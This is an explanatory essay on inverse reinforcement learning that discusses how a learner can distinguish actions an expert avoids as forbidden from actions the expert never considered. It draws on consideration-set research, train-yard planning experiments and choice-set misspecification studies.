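# Telling forbidden actions apart from unconsidered ones when learning from experts

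## What can it mean that an expert never takes an action?

Some AI systems learn what people value by watching experts at work. Engineers like this approach because people find it hard to write down everything they care about, and a skilled person's behaviour already reflects much of it. But every expert also leaves many actions untaken, and the learner has to interpret their absence. If the expert avoids an action because it does harm or breaks a rule, the learner should avoid it too. But the expert may never have considered the action, in which case its absence is poor evidence that anything is wrong with it.

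Suppose a courier has made 40 trips across a town, all by the main road, although a shorter route runs through a hospital courtyard. The courier values the main road at 5. The courier values the courtyard route at 8 if vehicles are allowed through, because it saves time, and at minus 12 if they aren't, because a van in the wrong place could hold up an ambulance. A delivery robot will soon take over the round, and its software can learn only from the record of the 40 trips, which doesn't mention the courtyard.

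The courtyard may have a gate that takes five minutes to open, so that even a courier who knew it well would prefer the main road. Or the hospital may prohibit through traffic. A big enough bonus for early delivery would outweigh the slow gate, but the ban is a *constraint*, a limit on allowed states or actions that holds however much reward a person could gain by breaking it. A *forbidden action* is one that the expert's values or rules exclude or make not worth taking, whether or not the expert ever thought of it. The term therefore covers both the slow gate and the ban.

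The expert may also be unable to take the action, whatever they value. If the courier's van is too tall for the archway, the courtyard was never on the *menu*, the set of options actually open to the expert. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) notes that a creature's top speed limits what it can choose. *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) gives the everyday example of a traveller who may or may not have a driving licence. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in an essay republished on the AI Alignment Forum, warn that a learner which wrongly believes a person capable of some action may conclude that the person places a high value on not taking it.

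The courier may also never have thought of the courtyard. The *consideration set* is the part of the menu that a person weighs before choosing, and an *unconsidered action* is an option on the menu that never enters that set. A person can know about an option and still not consider it. The courier may pass the archway every morning and know what lies behind it, yet never think of the courtyard as a way across town.

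The remaining explanation is chance. People do not choose the same way every time, so a courier who likes the courtyard might happen to take the main road on the days when somebody is keeping a record.

### Two questions, four cases

From here on, we assume that the van fits under the arch, so the courtyard is an available option. What the robot should do then depends on whether the courier considered the courtyard, and whether the courier would reject it on reflection, meaning with the relevant facts and time to think them over.

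Whether a courier has considered the courtyard doesn't determine whether driving through it is forbidden. Couriers who have considered it stay out on purpose if they know it is closed to traffic, and normally use it if they know it is open. Among those who have never considered it, some would be glad to hear of it, because they have been losing 3 points on every trip without knowing. Others would refuse to use it as soon as they heard that ambulances turn there, so for them the courtyard is both unconsidered and forbidden.

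An action can be both unconsidered and forbidden, so proof that an expert overlooked it would not make it acceptable. For example, most of the terrible things a courier could do on a round, such as driving along the pavement as a school lets out, have probably never occurred to the courier.

### Inferring values from behaviour

To judge how strongly 40 trips by the main road bear on each of the four cases, we need a model of how values turn into behaviour. The system learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of an expert's actions. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number for how much the expert values it, such as the courier's 5, 8 and minus 12. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the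 behaviour roughly maximises it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Recovering rewards is worthwhile, even though the robot could copy the trips, because rewards carry over to new situations. If roadworks close the main road, the 40 recordings of it will not help a robot that only imitates, but a robot with a correct value for the courtyard could tell whether to go through it.

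The method works on a large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model trained on about 110 million real journeys. Its suggested driving routes were identical to the drivers' own 15.9% more often than those of a hand-tuned baseline. One of the paper's examples is close to the courier's. In Nottingham, the map data listed a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed, so the routing system penalized it heavily. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for it from their trips, which corrected the mistake. The correction was possible only because people used the road. If they had all taken the long, narrow detour, their trips would have been consistent with the false listing.

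### What 40 trips rule out

Few people pick the best option every time, so many methods use a softer rule. Under the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the expert chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter, beta (β):

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option b in the set the expert is choosing from. The expert picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is large.

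The formula requires that set of options, but the learner isn't given it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), use the same rule to interpret many kinds of human feedback, from comparing two robot movements to switching the robot off. The options are explicit in a comparison, because the person sees both, but implicit in a demonstration, where the learner assumes that the person chose among all the trajectories he or she could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong. The set of options the learner believes the expert chose from is called the *assumed choice set*, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), classify the ways it can differ from the real one.

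Under the formula with β = 1, a courier who considers both routes and knows that the courtyard is allowed takes it with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. The courier takes the main road the other 4.7% of the time, so a single trip that way would be unremarkable, but forty in a row have a probability of 0.047⁴⁰, roughly 1 in 10⁵³. If the courtyard is forbidden, the probability of crossing it is 1 / (1 + e¹⁷), about one in 24 million trips. A courier who never considers the courtyard never enters it, whatever its value.

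| | Courtyard allowed (worth 8) | Courtyard forbidden (worth −12) |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier considers it** | Uses it on about 95% of trips; 40 absences practically impossible | Uses it about once in 24 million trips; 40 absences practically certain |
| **Courier never considers it** | Never uses it; 40 absences certain | Never uses it; 40 absences certain |

So the trips rule out the case where the courtyard is allowed and the courier considered it. They do almost nothing to distinguish the other three cases, since each predicts the same record. The probability that the courtyard is forbidden must therefore also depend on something besides the trips.

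The elimination hardly depends on β, because even a courier who tossed a coin before every trip would miss the courtyard forty times in a row only once in about a trillion attempts. But it does depend on the courier making a fresh choice on each trip. A courier who compared the routes on the first morning, happened to pick the main road and then followed habit has chosen only once, and an accident with a 4.7% chance is not strange.

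The calculation also assumes that a courier who thinks about the courtyard knows how good an option it is. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who sets out for a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knows the café is closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, a courier who had once seen an old no-entry sign and believed it would avoid the courtyard all forty times, even if the hospital had opened it to traffic years ago.

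### Two errors

With three cases left, the robot can make two kinds of mistake. It may treat the courtyard as forbidden when the courier just overlooked an allowed shortcut. It then loses 3 points on every trip for as long as it drives the round, and probably nobody notices, because it does exactly what the expert did. Or it may assume the courier overlooked the courtyard and drive through when doing so is forbidden. Each such trip lowers the score from 5 to minus 12, a 17-point loss that cancels the gain from between five and six allowed crossings. The person harmed may be a patient in an ambulance.

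On those numbers, a robot loses little by being cautious about a single shortcut. It loses more when experts leave out a great deal, because a robot that copies every omission can never do better than the person it learned from. It could also ask the courier, but that takes time. The problem is growing more pressing because AI systems now find options that experts missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model took about 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, that experts had not found in two years of review.

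### Where the idea of a consideration set came from

A competent courier might make forty trips without considering a shortcut, because people may choose from only some of the options open to them. This idea goes back at least to Simon, who was arguing against an economics that assumed people had near-complete knowledge of their situation and the skill to compute the best course of action. His elements of a model of choice included both the full set of alternatives and the smaller subset that a person "considers" or "perceives". In chess, for example, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that a simple search procedure cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100.

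Marketing researchers have their own version of the idea. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, trace it to John Howard and Jagdish Sheth, who wrote in 1969 of a buyer's "evoked set" of brands. Shoppers who could choose among more than 30 shampoos seriously considered a median of only four. Hauser and Wernerfelt also cite an earlier analysis by Hauser, in which the limits of people's consideration sets accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in their choices, and a model of their preferences added the other 22%. Shampoo buyers are not experts, and a poor shampoo does little harm, so a professional courier may well overlook less. Still, figures like these make it hard to presume that an option nobody takes was considered and rejected.

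The marketing literature has names for the two kinds of neglect. According to Shocker and colleagues, Narayana and Markin in 1975 called a brand "inept" if the buyer knows it and has ruled it out, for instance after a bad experience, and "inert" if the buyer knows it but has never seriously considered it. The buyer purchases neither kind. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), the economists Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, who credit the term "consideration set" to Wright and Barbour (1977), point out that a firm with an unpopular product needs to know which problem it has. The firm has to improve a product that consumers dislike, but improving it won't help if they have never noticed it.

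## Why do people leave options unconsidered?

Shoppers usually compare the few shampoo brands that come to mind, rather than examining every one on the shelf and ruling most of them out. People overlook some kinds of option far more than others, and they tend to overlook the ones that have usually turned out badly. This matters for the delivery robot because, if experts overlooked options at random, it could learn nothing about whether the courtyard is a good route from the courier never having thought of it.

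### Cheap values first, careful ones second

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues divide a decision into two stages, each with its own kind of value. On their account, people first bring a few options to mind using *cached values*, which are rough averages of how well each option has turned out across many past situations and take almost no effort to look up. They then choose among those options using *context-specific values*, which are estimates of how well each would turn out now and take longer because people have to think through the consequences. For example, a cook may think of steak because it has usually turned out well, and realise only on reflection that tonight's guest is a vegetarian.

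Morris and colleagues simulated the trade-off between examining actions and performing them, using an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's value in the current context takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that examines every action finds the best one but has time to perform it only once, while an agent that examines none can act 41 times but must rely on cached values. Agents did best when they examined between 2 and 12 actions, as long as past values were an imperfect guide to present ones. When there were only 20 possible actions and each was slow to perform, examining all of them was nearly as good.

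So a sensible person with many options will ignore almost all of them. They can then miss options that are good now but have usually been bad, such as cutting through an open hospital courtyard. Most courtyards a courier comes across are dead ends or private property, so "cut through the courtyard" has a low cached value, even if this particular courtyard would save time on every trip.

### What comes to mind at dinner

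To test whether people work this way, Morris and colleagues needed situations in which the two kinds of value differ. In their first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every food they had thought of, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited that evening.

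The foods that came to mind were mostly ones people generally liked. People rated 66% of them above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, compared with 49% above and 33% below for suitability that evening. They then chose mainly by suitability. Of the foods they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% below, and general liking made no clear difference. A follow-up tested whether people were just thinking of what they ate most often. Frequency did matter, but general liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly.

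One limitation of the dinner experiments is that nobody can list all the foods that did not come to mind. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using exactly twelve options, the months of the year. Participants first learned, over 132 paid choices, that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the experimenters stressed that the earlier points no longer mattered. High-scoring months still came to mind more often, but once a month had come to mind, its old score had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

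The effect of past value was small, however, and the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, perhaps because extremes are memorable. When every month lost points, the effect of value disappeared, for reasons that Morris and colleagues leave open. All these results depend on people correctly remembering, a few moments later, what they had thought of.

People find it hard to search for bad options without thinking of good ones. Participants asked which dinner they would *least* like somebody to cook for them were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than those choosing their favourite were to think of a food they disliked. A courier asked to list everything a delivery robot must never do might likewise think of ordinary, sensible actions first.

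### The train yard

The dinner studies don't show people missing the best option, because no outsider can say which dinner was best. For *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) built a game and set its scoring, so they knew the best move.

The player moves around a grid that represents a train yard, pushing cargo onto targets. Valuable cargo earns 2 points on its target and less valuable cargo earns 1. A train advances one square per move. If it hits cargo, the player loses 2 points or 1, depending on the cargo. If it hits the player, the player loses 4. Any collision stops the train. The player can flip a switch to turn the train 90 degrees. Each round lasts five moves.

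Players practised on 60 rounds in which flipping a switch often saved cargo without any loss, while pushing cargo in front of a train only wasted it. They then faced two new kinds of problem. In a *switch sacrifice*, the best move is to divert the train away from valuable cargo and into less valuable cargo. In a *push sacrifice*, the best move is to push less valuable cargo into the train's path, which stops the train before it reaches the valuable cargo. Zhang and colleagues matched the points at stake in the two kinds of sacrifice. The test also included new "control" problems of two familiar kinds, in which the player had to push cargo onto its target or switch the train harmlessly away.

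In the first experiment (255 players after exclusions), everyone had to wait seven seconds before moving. In the second (136 after exclusions), some players had the same wait and others had to finish within seven seconds.

| Share of problems solved | First experiment (wait) | Second experiment (wait) | Second experiment (time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push control | 94.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Switch control | 96.0% | 95.5% | 87.6% |
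| Switch sacrifice | 94.5% | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Push sacrifice | 62.5% | 59.7% | 36.9% |

Players did as well on the switch sacrifice as on the problems they had practised, but missed more than a third of the push sacrifices. The wait also helped most on push sacrifices, where it raised success by about 23 points, compared with 12 on switch sacrifices.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether a player's first success made later ones more likely, as it should if the difficulty was that the idea had not occurred to people. After solving one push sacrifice, players became 12.8 percentage points more likely to solve later ones, beyond their gradual improvement with practice. Switch sacrifices showed no such jump, but success on them was already near 95%, which left little room for one.

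A third experiment removed the practice rounds for some players and put everyone under the time limit. Practice raised success on switch sacrifices from 53.1% to 66.0% but made almost no difference on push sacrifices (15.6% without practice, 17.4% with it). This fits the idea that practice taught players to think of switches but not of pushes. It doesn't show that practice caused the blind spot, since players who had never practised also had it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people have spent their lives avoiding collisions and have very little experience of causing one to prevent a worse one.

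### A planner with the same blind spot

People's thoughts are hard to inspect, so Zhang and colleagues built a machine planner whose parts they could examine. First, a neural network trained on 200,000 puzzles of the kinds used for practice quickly estimates the value of each possible move. A second component then simulates sequences of moves to correct these estimates, starting with the moves the network rated highly. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has the same broad design.

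The planner did worst on push sacrifices, though the gap narrowed as it ran more simulations. It did worst there because the network rated the push too low, so the planner often failed to simulate it and never corrected the mistake. In switch sacrifices the network rated the switch too highly, but this did no harm because the planner then simulated the switch early and found that it was still the best move. When Zhang and colleagues removed the network's estimates, push sacrifices were no longer especially difficult.

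A low first estimate can therefore prevent its own correction, even in a program with no rule against pushing anything. This mechanism is enough to produce the pattern. It is still uncertain whether people share it, but a version of the planner fitted the players' choices better than either component did alone. The best fit also assigned about 2,800 simulations to the hurried players and about 3,900 to the players who had to wait.

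### Did the players overlook the push or refuse it?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the missed pushes as cases where players didn't consider pushing. They argue that players had no moral reason to hold back, since the objects were only cargo. Players had also shown, by using the switch, that they were willing to sacrifice cheap cargo for valuable cargo.

Players might still have disliked *pushing* in particular. The game is modelled on the trolley problem, in which many people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five but would not push somebody in front of it. Zhang and colleagues reply that a plain refusal should not depend on how long a player has to think. But haste may change what people are willing to do, which would weaken this argument. *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) found that people who answered faster were more likely to reject killing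 one person to save many when this severely wronged an innocent person. But *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, with about 1,100 participants, found no general effect. People accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. The cargo game has no victims, so a reluctance strengthened by haste seems unlikely to explain a 23-point difference, but the time limit alone doesn't rule it out.

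A player who didn't understand that a collision stops the train would also miss the push, and would also improve suddenly after seeing it work once. We therefore can't tell from this improvement whether players had misunderstood the rules or failed to consider pushing. The time limit is better for distinguishing the two, because extra seconds shouldn't teach anybody the rules.

Perhaps push sacrifices are harder. Intercepting a moving train takes more planning than pushing a crate to a fixed spot, and time pressure does the most harm on hard problems. There is some evidence against this, because the planner improved at a similar rate on all four kinds of problem when it ran without its trained network. But a puzzle that is easy for random simulation could still be hard for a person.

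Players may also have thought of the push and misjudged it. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the game is simple enough that anyone who pictures the push can see it saves the valuable cargo. A model that chose directly from the network's quick estimates, without simulation, also fitted players' choices much worse.

The evidence as a whole makes oversight the best explanation of most of the missed pushes. But every step of the argument relies on Zhang and colleagues knowing that the push was the best move, which let them reason that anybody who considered it would have made it. The delivery robot lacks that kind of knowledge, and a system trying to learn what the players value couldn't start with it either.

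A rough calculation shows how wrong such a system might be. Suppose it treats each sacrifice problem as a choice between the best move and a move that scores one point less, and assumes that players always consider both. It uses the Boltzmann-rational rule and sets β from the switch sacrifices, where it takes the one-point difference as known. From the first experiment, it would then estimate that the push was better by only about 0.2 points. From the hurried players, it would estimate that the push was *worse* by about 0.3 points, as if they disliked pushing cargo.

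### When a prohibition keeps an action out of mind

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, found evidence that people may fail to consider an action because it is prohibited. Oversight and prohibition, treated so far as rival explanations, may therefore both apply to the same action.

Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various actions were possible for that person. The 144 actions were ordinary (hailing a taxi), improbable (fixing the car by banging on it), physically impossible (teleporting), immoral (sneaking onto public transport) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to reflect.

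Hurried participants were much more likely to call immoral acts impossible. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips says that participants under time pressure called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports rates for immoral acts of as many as half without time to reflect and a quarter with it, so the two accounts differ on how common the judgement is among people who reflect. In a post about the research, Phillips (2017) adds that hurried judgements of what somebody "could", "might" or "may" do showed a similar pattern.

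Cushman's explanation is that most immoral acts are poor solutions to everyday problems, so people who don't consider them save effort and avoid temptation. Consistent with this, the review *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) concludes that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable.

Later studies have replicated the main result. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, did so in a registered report, for which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect the data. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* found the result again with 240 actions and 192 participants, and tested two other explanations. If hurried people were answering at random, all their answers should have moved towards the middle. If they were simply inclined to say no, they should have said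 it more often about everything. Neither happened, and hurried people were slightly more willing to call physically impossible acts possible.

This is limited evidence about the courier. Participants saw the action on a screen, so the experimenter had already brought it to mind. Calling an act impossible is also different from never thinking of it, and participants may sometimes have used "impossible" as a quick way of saying "out of the question". Watkins and Brandt found that the effect varied with how immoral an act was, for instance between killing a person and torturing a child. Driving through a closed courtyard is a far milder offence, so the effect there may be weak. Setting the stories in a war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible, didn't change the effect in the way they expected, so the quick judgement may follow a person's general moral habits more closely than the rules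 of the particular situation.

If forbidding an action makes people even modestly less likely to think of it, that changes what the robot should conclude from an oversight. Suppose the courtyard is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and couriers fail to think of 40% of allowed shortcuts. After forty trips by the main road, the probability that the courtyard is forbidden is about 71%, because the trips rule out only the case where it is allowed and the courier considered it. If the robot then learns that the courier never thought of the courtyard, the new probability depends on how often couriers overlook forbidden shortcuts. It falls to 50% if they overlook 40% of them, the same rate as for allowed shortcuts, but only to 67% if they overlook 80%. These rates are invented, but they show how proof of an oversight could leave the robot nearly as cautious as before.

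### Options that aren't worth the thought

People also leave options out for a more businesslike reason, which is that thinking takes effort. In Hauser and Wernerfelt's model of shoppers, a person adds an option to the consideration set only if the expected improvement in the final choice is greater than the cost of evaluating it. The courier already has a route worth 5, so with evaluation cost c and an uncertain courtyard value r, the rule is:

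consider the courtyard if E[max(5, r)] − 5 > c

The maximum appears because a courier who finds the courtyard closed can still take the main road, and so loses only the effort of finding out. If the courier thinks the courtyard has a 10% chance of being open, the expected gain is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 points per trip. A phone call that takes 2 points of effort isn't worth making for a single delivery, but it is worth making for seven, when the expected gain reaches 2.1 points.

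A courier with forty trips to make should therefore have made the call, so the effort of evaluating an option doesn't by itself explain forty omissions well. It explains one-off decisions better. But the rule assumes that the courier has a rough estimate of the courtyard's prospects, and people who have never thought of an option don't deliberately estimate whether it is worth thinking about. Morris and colleagues see a parallel between the expected values in this model and the cached values in their own account, which would supply such an estimate without deliberate effort.

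Higher stakes should lead people to consider options they had skipped because evaluating them takes effort, but not options that a prohibition keeps out of mind. If customers begin to pay ten times as much for fast delivery, a courier who had never bothered to look into shortcuts has a good reason to start, but any prohibition on a shortcut still applies. In practice the two cases may be hard to tell apart, because a large enough bonus also tempts people to break rules. A courier who suddenly starts using the courtyard could have just discovered the shortcut or could be breaking a rule.

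### What a learner could see

An ordinary record of somebody's work might contain a few signs that they had overlooked an option. The clearest is a sudden, lasting change after they first use it. If roadworks force the courier through the courtyard one morning and the courier goes that way every day afterwards, the courier had probably overlooked the shortcut, although the hospital might have opened it to traffic that same week. The forty recorded trips can't contain this sign because they include no first use of the courtyard.

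Time stamps can also help tell the two apart. If an omission is more common on busy days than on slack ones, as it was for push sacrifices, that suggests oversight. But a courier in a hurry also has more to gain from a shortcut and less time to wait at a gate, so busy and slack days differ in more than time to think. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the time limit at random.

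People already treat long repetition as a sign of habit when they watch each other. Participants in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* predicted whether somebody would take a habitual route or a new shortcut. They were more likely to predict the habitual route when the person had repeated it more often, had acted very consistently in the past, or was short of time. These findings are about what observers believe, and the observers could be mistaken, but they suggest that forty identical trips look more like one old habit than like forty separate decisions against the courtyard.

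A learner with records from many jobs could also estimate which kinds of action have usually turned out badly, since cached values would keep those from coming to mind. But those actions are also more likely to be bad this time. Eye movements or response times, if recorded, may give more direct evidence of what a person attended to.

Other signs appear only when someone intervenes. An experimenter can impose a delay at random, vary people's earlier training, or ask them right after a decision what they thought about. The simplest intervention is to mention the courtyard to the courier. A courier who had overlooked an open shortcut should start using it, although some might do so only because they took the remark as an instruction.

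Anyone who questions an expert should also give them time to answer. In one story from *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Across twelve such stories, time pressure made participants more likely to say that merely improbable actions, such as finding a nut-free cake in the house, were not permissible. An expert who has only a second or two to reply may call an action wrong because it is unusual.

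## What goes wrong if the learner assumes every option was weighed?

Most methods that use the Boltzmann-rational formula put every possible route in the assumed choice set, as if the courier had weighed them all. In a 2020 workshop paper, Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when the assumed set differs from the real one. They call this mismatch *choice set misspecification*.

In one example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts in dull packaging and a more expensive pack that holds fewer peanuts but looks flashy. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and would rather pay more for fewer peanuts.

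A robot could misjudge the courier just as badly. Suppose it knows that the courtyard is open and saves time, but not whether the courier likes saving time. It gives even odds to a courier who gains 3 points from the time saved and one who loses 3 points, perhaps because they enjoy the drive. With β = 1, it expects the first to take the main road on 4.7% of trips and the second on 95.3%. If the real courier likes saving time but has never thought of the courtyard, the robot sees only trips by the main road. After one trip it is 95% sure that the courier prefers a long drive, and after two it is 99.8% sure. Because of one overlooked shortcut, it may then choose slow routes all over town and lose the courier far more than 3 points a trip.

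### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues sort the mistakes by whether the person's set includes the best option from the person's and robot's sets combined, and by whether the robot's set leaves out options that the person weighed, adds options that the person didn't weigh, or does both. This gives five classes once they exclude cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set, which the robot would detect at once and could handle by falling back on some safe behaviour.

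The experiments tested each class in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A traveller starts in the top left corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right. The robot is given the value the simulated human places on the goal. From one demonstrated path, it has to infer the values the human places on touching lava and on each extra move.

For every class, they drew six random pairs of sets in each grid, one set for the human and one for the robot. The human demonstrated the best path in its own set. They then compared a robot that assumed the human's real set with one that assumed the wrong set. *Regret* is how much less reward the misinformed robot earned than the other, judged by the human's true values. It is negative when assuming the wrong set happened to help.

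| Class | Did the human's set include the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in B3, 2.06, comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst of the 24 runs had a regret of 24.7, half the total for the class. The mean is therefore better evidence that a wrong set can do great harm than of how often it will.

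The courier's forty trips could belong to two of these classes. Suppose the robot assumes the courier considered the courtyard, but the courier never did. If the courtyard is closed to traffic, the main road is the best route, and the robot still reaches the right conclusion (A2). If the courtyard is open, the courier overlooked the best route, and the robot reaches the wrong conclusion (B2). The robot can't determine which class the trips belong to without first establishing whether the courtyard is open, which is what it is trying to learn from them.

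### When the errors cancel

The regrets for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. The expected regret is zero if any pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order and the human would choose the same option from both sets.

The proof takes a few lines. Let R(X, c) be the reward the robot earns after it sees the choice c and assumes the set X. If the human's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then:

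regret = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If the real set is Y and the robot assumes X, the choice is still c, so the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. Since the two situations are equally likely, the two regrets cancel on average.

The theorem is little help with overlooked options, because neither of its conditions is likely to hold. It is much more common for a person to leave out an option that a robot would include than the reverse, so the pairs are lopsided. The cancellation also covers only oversights that didn't affect the choice, and a courier who overlooked an open courtyard would have chosen differently if it had come to mind.

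Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic oversight in a fifth grid. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a journey ends, so the simulated human considered only paths that ended there, all of which were long and crossed lava. The robot assumed the human had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it inferred that the human had rejected that path. Regret was 0.67, nearly three times the average for B2, although the robot had made only one small mistake about what the human had considered.

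### Learning the opposite of the truth

The disasters in B3 happen when the human's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the human wanted everything that is bad about that choice. In one example, the human has only two poor paths in mind and picks the one that touches slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the other poor path, and every alternative it does contain is shorter and touches less lava. The robot concludes that the human wants to touch lava and to take as long as possible, when the human wants neither.

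In the same example, a robot whose set of options still included the rejected path correctly learned how the human felt about lava, although it still thought the human liked a long journey. B2 is usually milder than B3 because the robot's set in B2 keeps every option the human weighed, including those the human rejected as worse.

That protection fails if the human weighed only one option. A courier who has only ever thought of the main road hasn't rejected any other route. If the courtyard is open and the robot's set consists of the two routes, the main road is the worse of the two for the courier, and the robot infers the opposite of the courier's preferences. The simulated robots in the grids saw one demonstration each, and a robot that saw forty trips would be much surer of the same mistake.

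### Giving people credit for what they cannot show

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study the problem in assistive robotics, where many users have disabilities or little practice with the controls. In their main example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright by guiding it with a joystick. The arm has many joints, and the best this user can do is spill three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have made any movement, it finds that most alternatives spill less and concludes that the user wanted to spill coffee.

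Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a robot will always be somewhat wrong about what its user could have done, so it should choose the safer way to be wrong. For their analysis, they assume that users always pick the best movement in their set, which means that β is infinite. Every candidate reward function then either makes the demonstration the best option in the assumed set or is ruled out. They prove four propositions:

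- A robot whose assumed set is too large becomes overconfident, and one whose set is too small stays too uncertain. Each added option can only rule out more reward functions. The standard of comparison is a robot that knows the user's real set.
- In the worst case, a robot with too large a set becomes certain of the wrong reward function. This happens when the set contains a movement that the user would have preferred but couldn't make.
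- In the worst case, a robot with too small a set learns nothing. If the set contains only the demonstration itself, every reward function explains it equally well.
- A robot can't simply wait for users to reveal everything they can do, because users who are trying to teach rarely demonstrate bad movements. If a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot will see the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations.

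The first proposition also requires the robot to start without a strong prior over reward functions. If the robot initially gives one reward function 98% probability and a new option rules it out, the robot ends up less certain than before.

Since waiting doesn't work, Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot generate the alternatives. It starts with the user's demonstrations and adds versions that the user could surely have produced. Some add small random errors to the user's movement, while others use fewer joystick commands or hold the joystick steadier. The robot then applies the Boltzmann rule to this small set. Most of the generated movements spill more coffee than the user's did, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

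Tests of the method used simulated users with various handicaps, such as a traveller who could see only nearby lava and a driver who had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The method correctly inferred these users' goals from their flawed demonstrations. Robots that assumed the users could do anything were overconfident, as the theory predicts.

Ten students then taught a real robot arm three tasks: dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker and carrying coffee. The robot estimated what they wanted more accurately with the new method than when it compared their demonstrations with every possible movement. The students also said they trusted the robot more with the new method. Considering only random errors worked less well than the full method, so the set of alternatives has to be informative as well as small.

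The experimenters designed every task so that nobody could demonstrate it properly. This fairly tested whether the method helps people with limited control, but it couldn't measure how much worse the method performs when people can do exactly what they want. In that case, the robot may give too little weight to a deliberate choice.

### A large set or a small one?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, but Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small one. The two papers also report opposite effects on confidence. In the grids, adding options the human hadn't weighed tended to make the robot less sure than it should have been, and leaving options out while keeping the best one tended to make it too sure.

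Both can be right. Suppose there are two shortcuts, the courtyard and a riverside lane, and the robot knows that exactly one is closed to traffic but not which. As before, an open shortcut is worth 8, a closed one minus 12 and the main road 5. The robot starts out thinking each shortcut is equally likely to be the closed one, then sees one trip by the main road.

| Assumed choice set | Probability that the courtyard is the closed one (β = 1) | The same with unlimited rationality |
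|---|---|---|
| Main road only | 50% | 50% |
| Main road and courtyard | 95% | 100% |
| Main road, courtyard and lane | 50% | No answer |

If the courier weighed only the main road, the robot should stay at 50%, and assuming that the courier also weighed the courtyard makes it overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey describe this effect. If the courier weighed both the main road and the courtyard, the robot should be 95% sure. Assuming that the courier weighed the lane too makes the robot underconfident, as in the grids. The lane cancels what the robot had learned, because skipping an open lane is just as odd as skipping an open courtyard.

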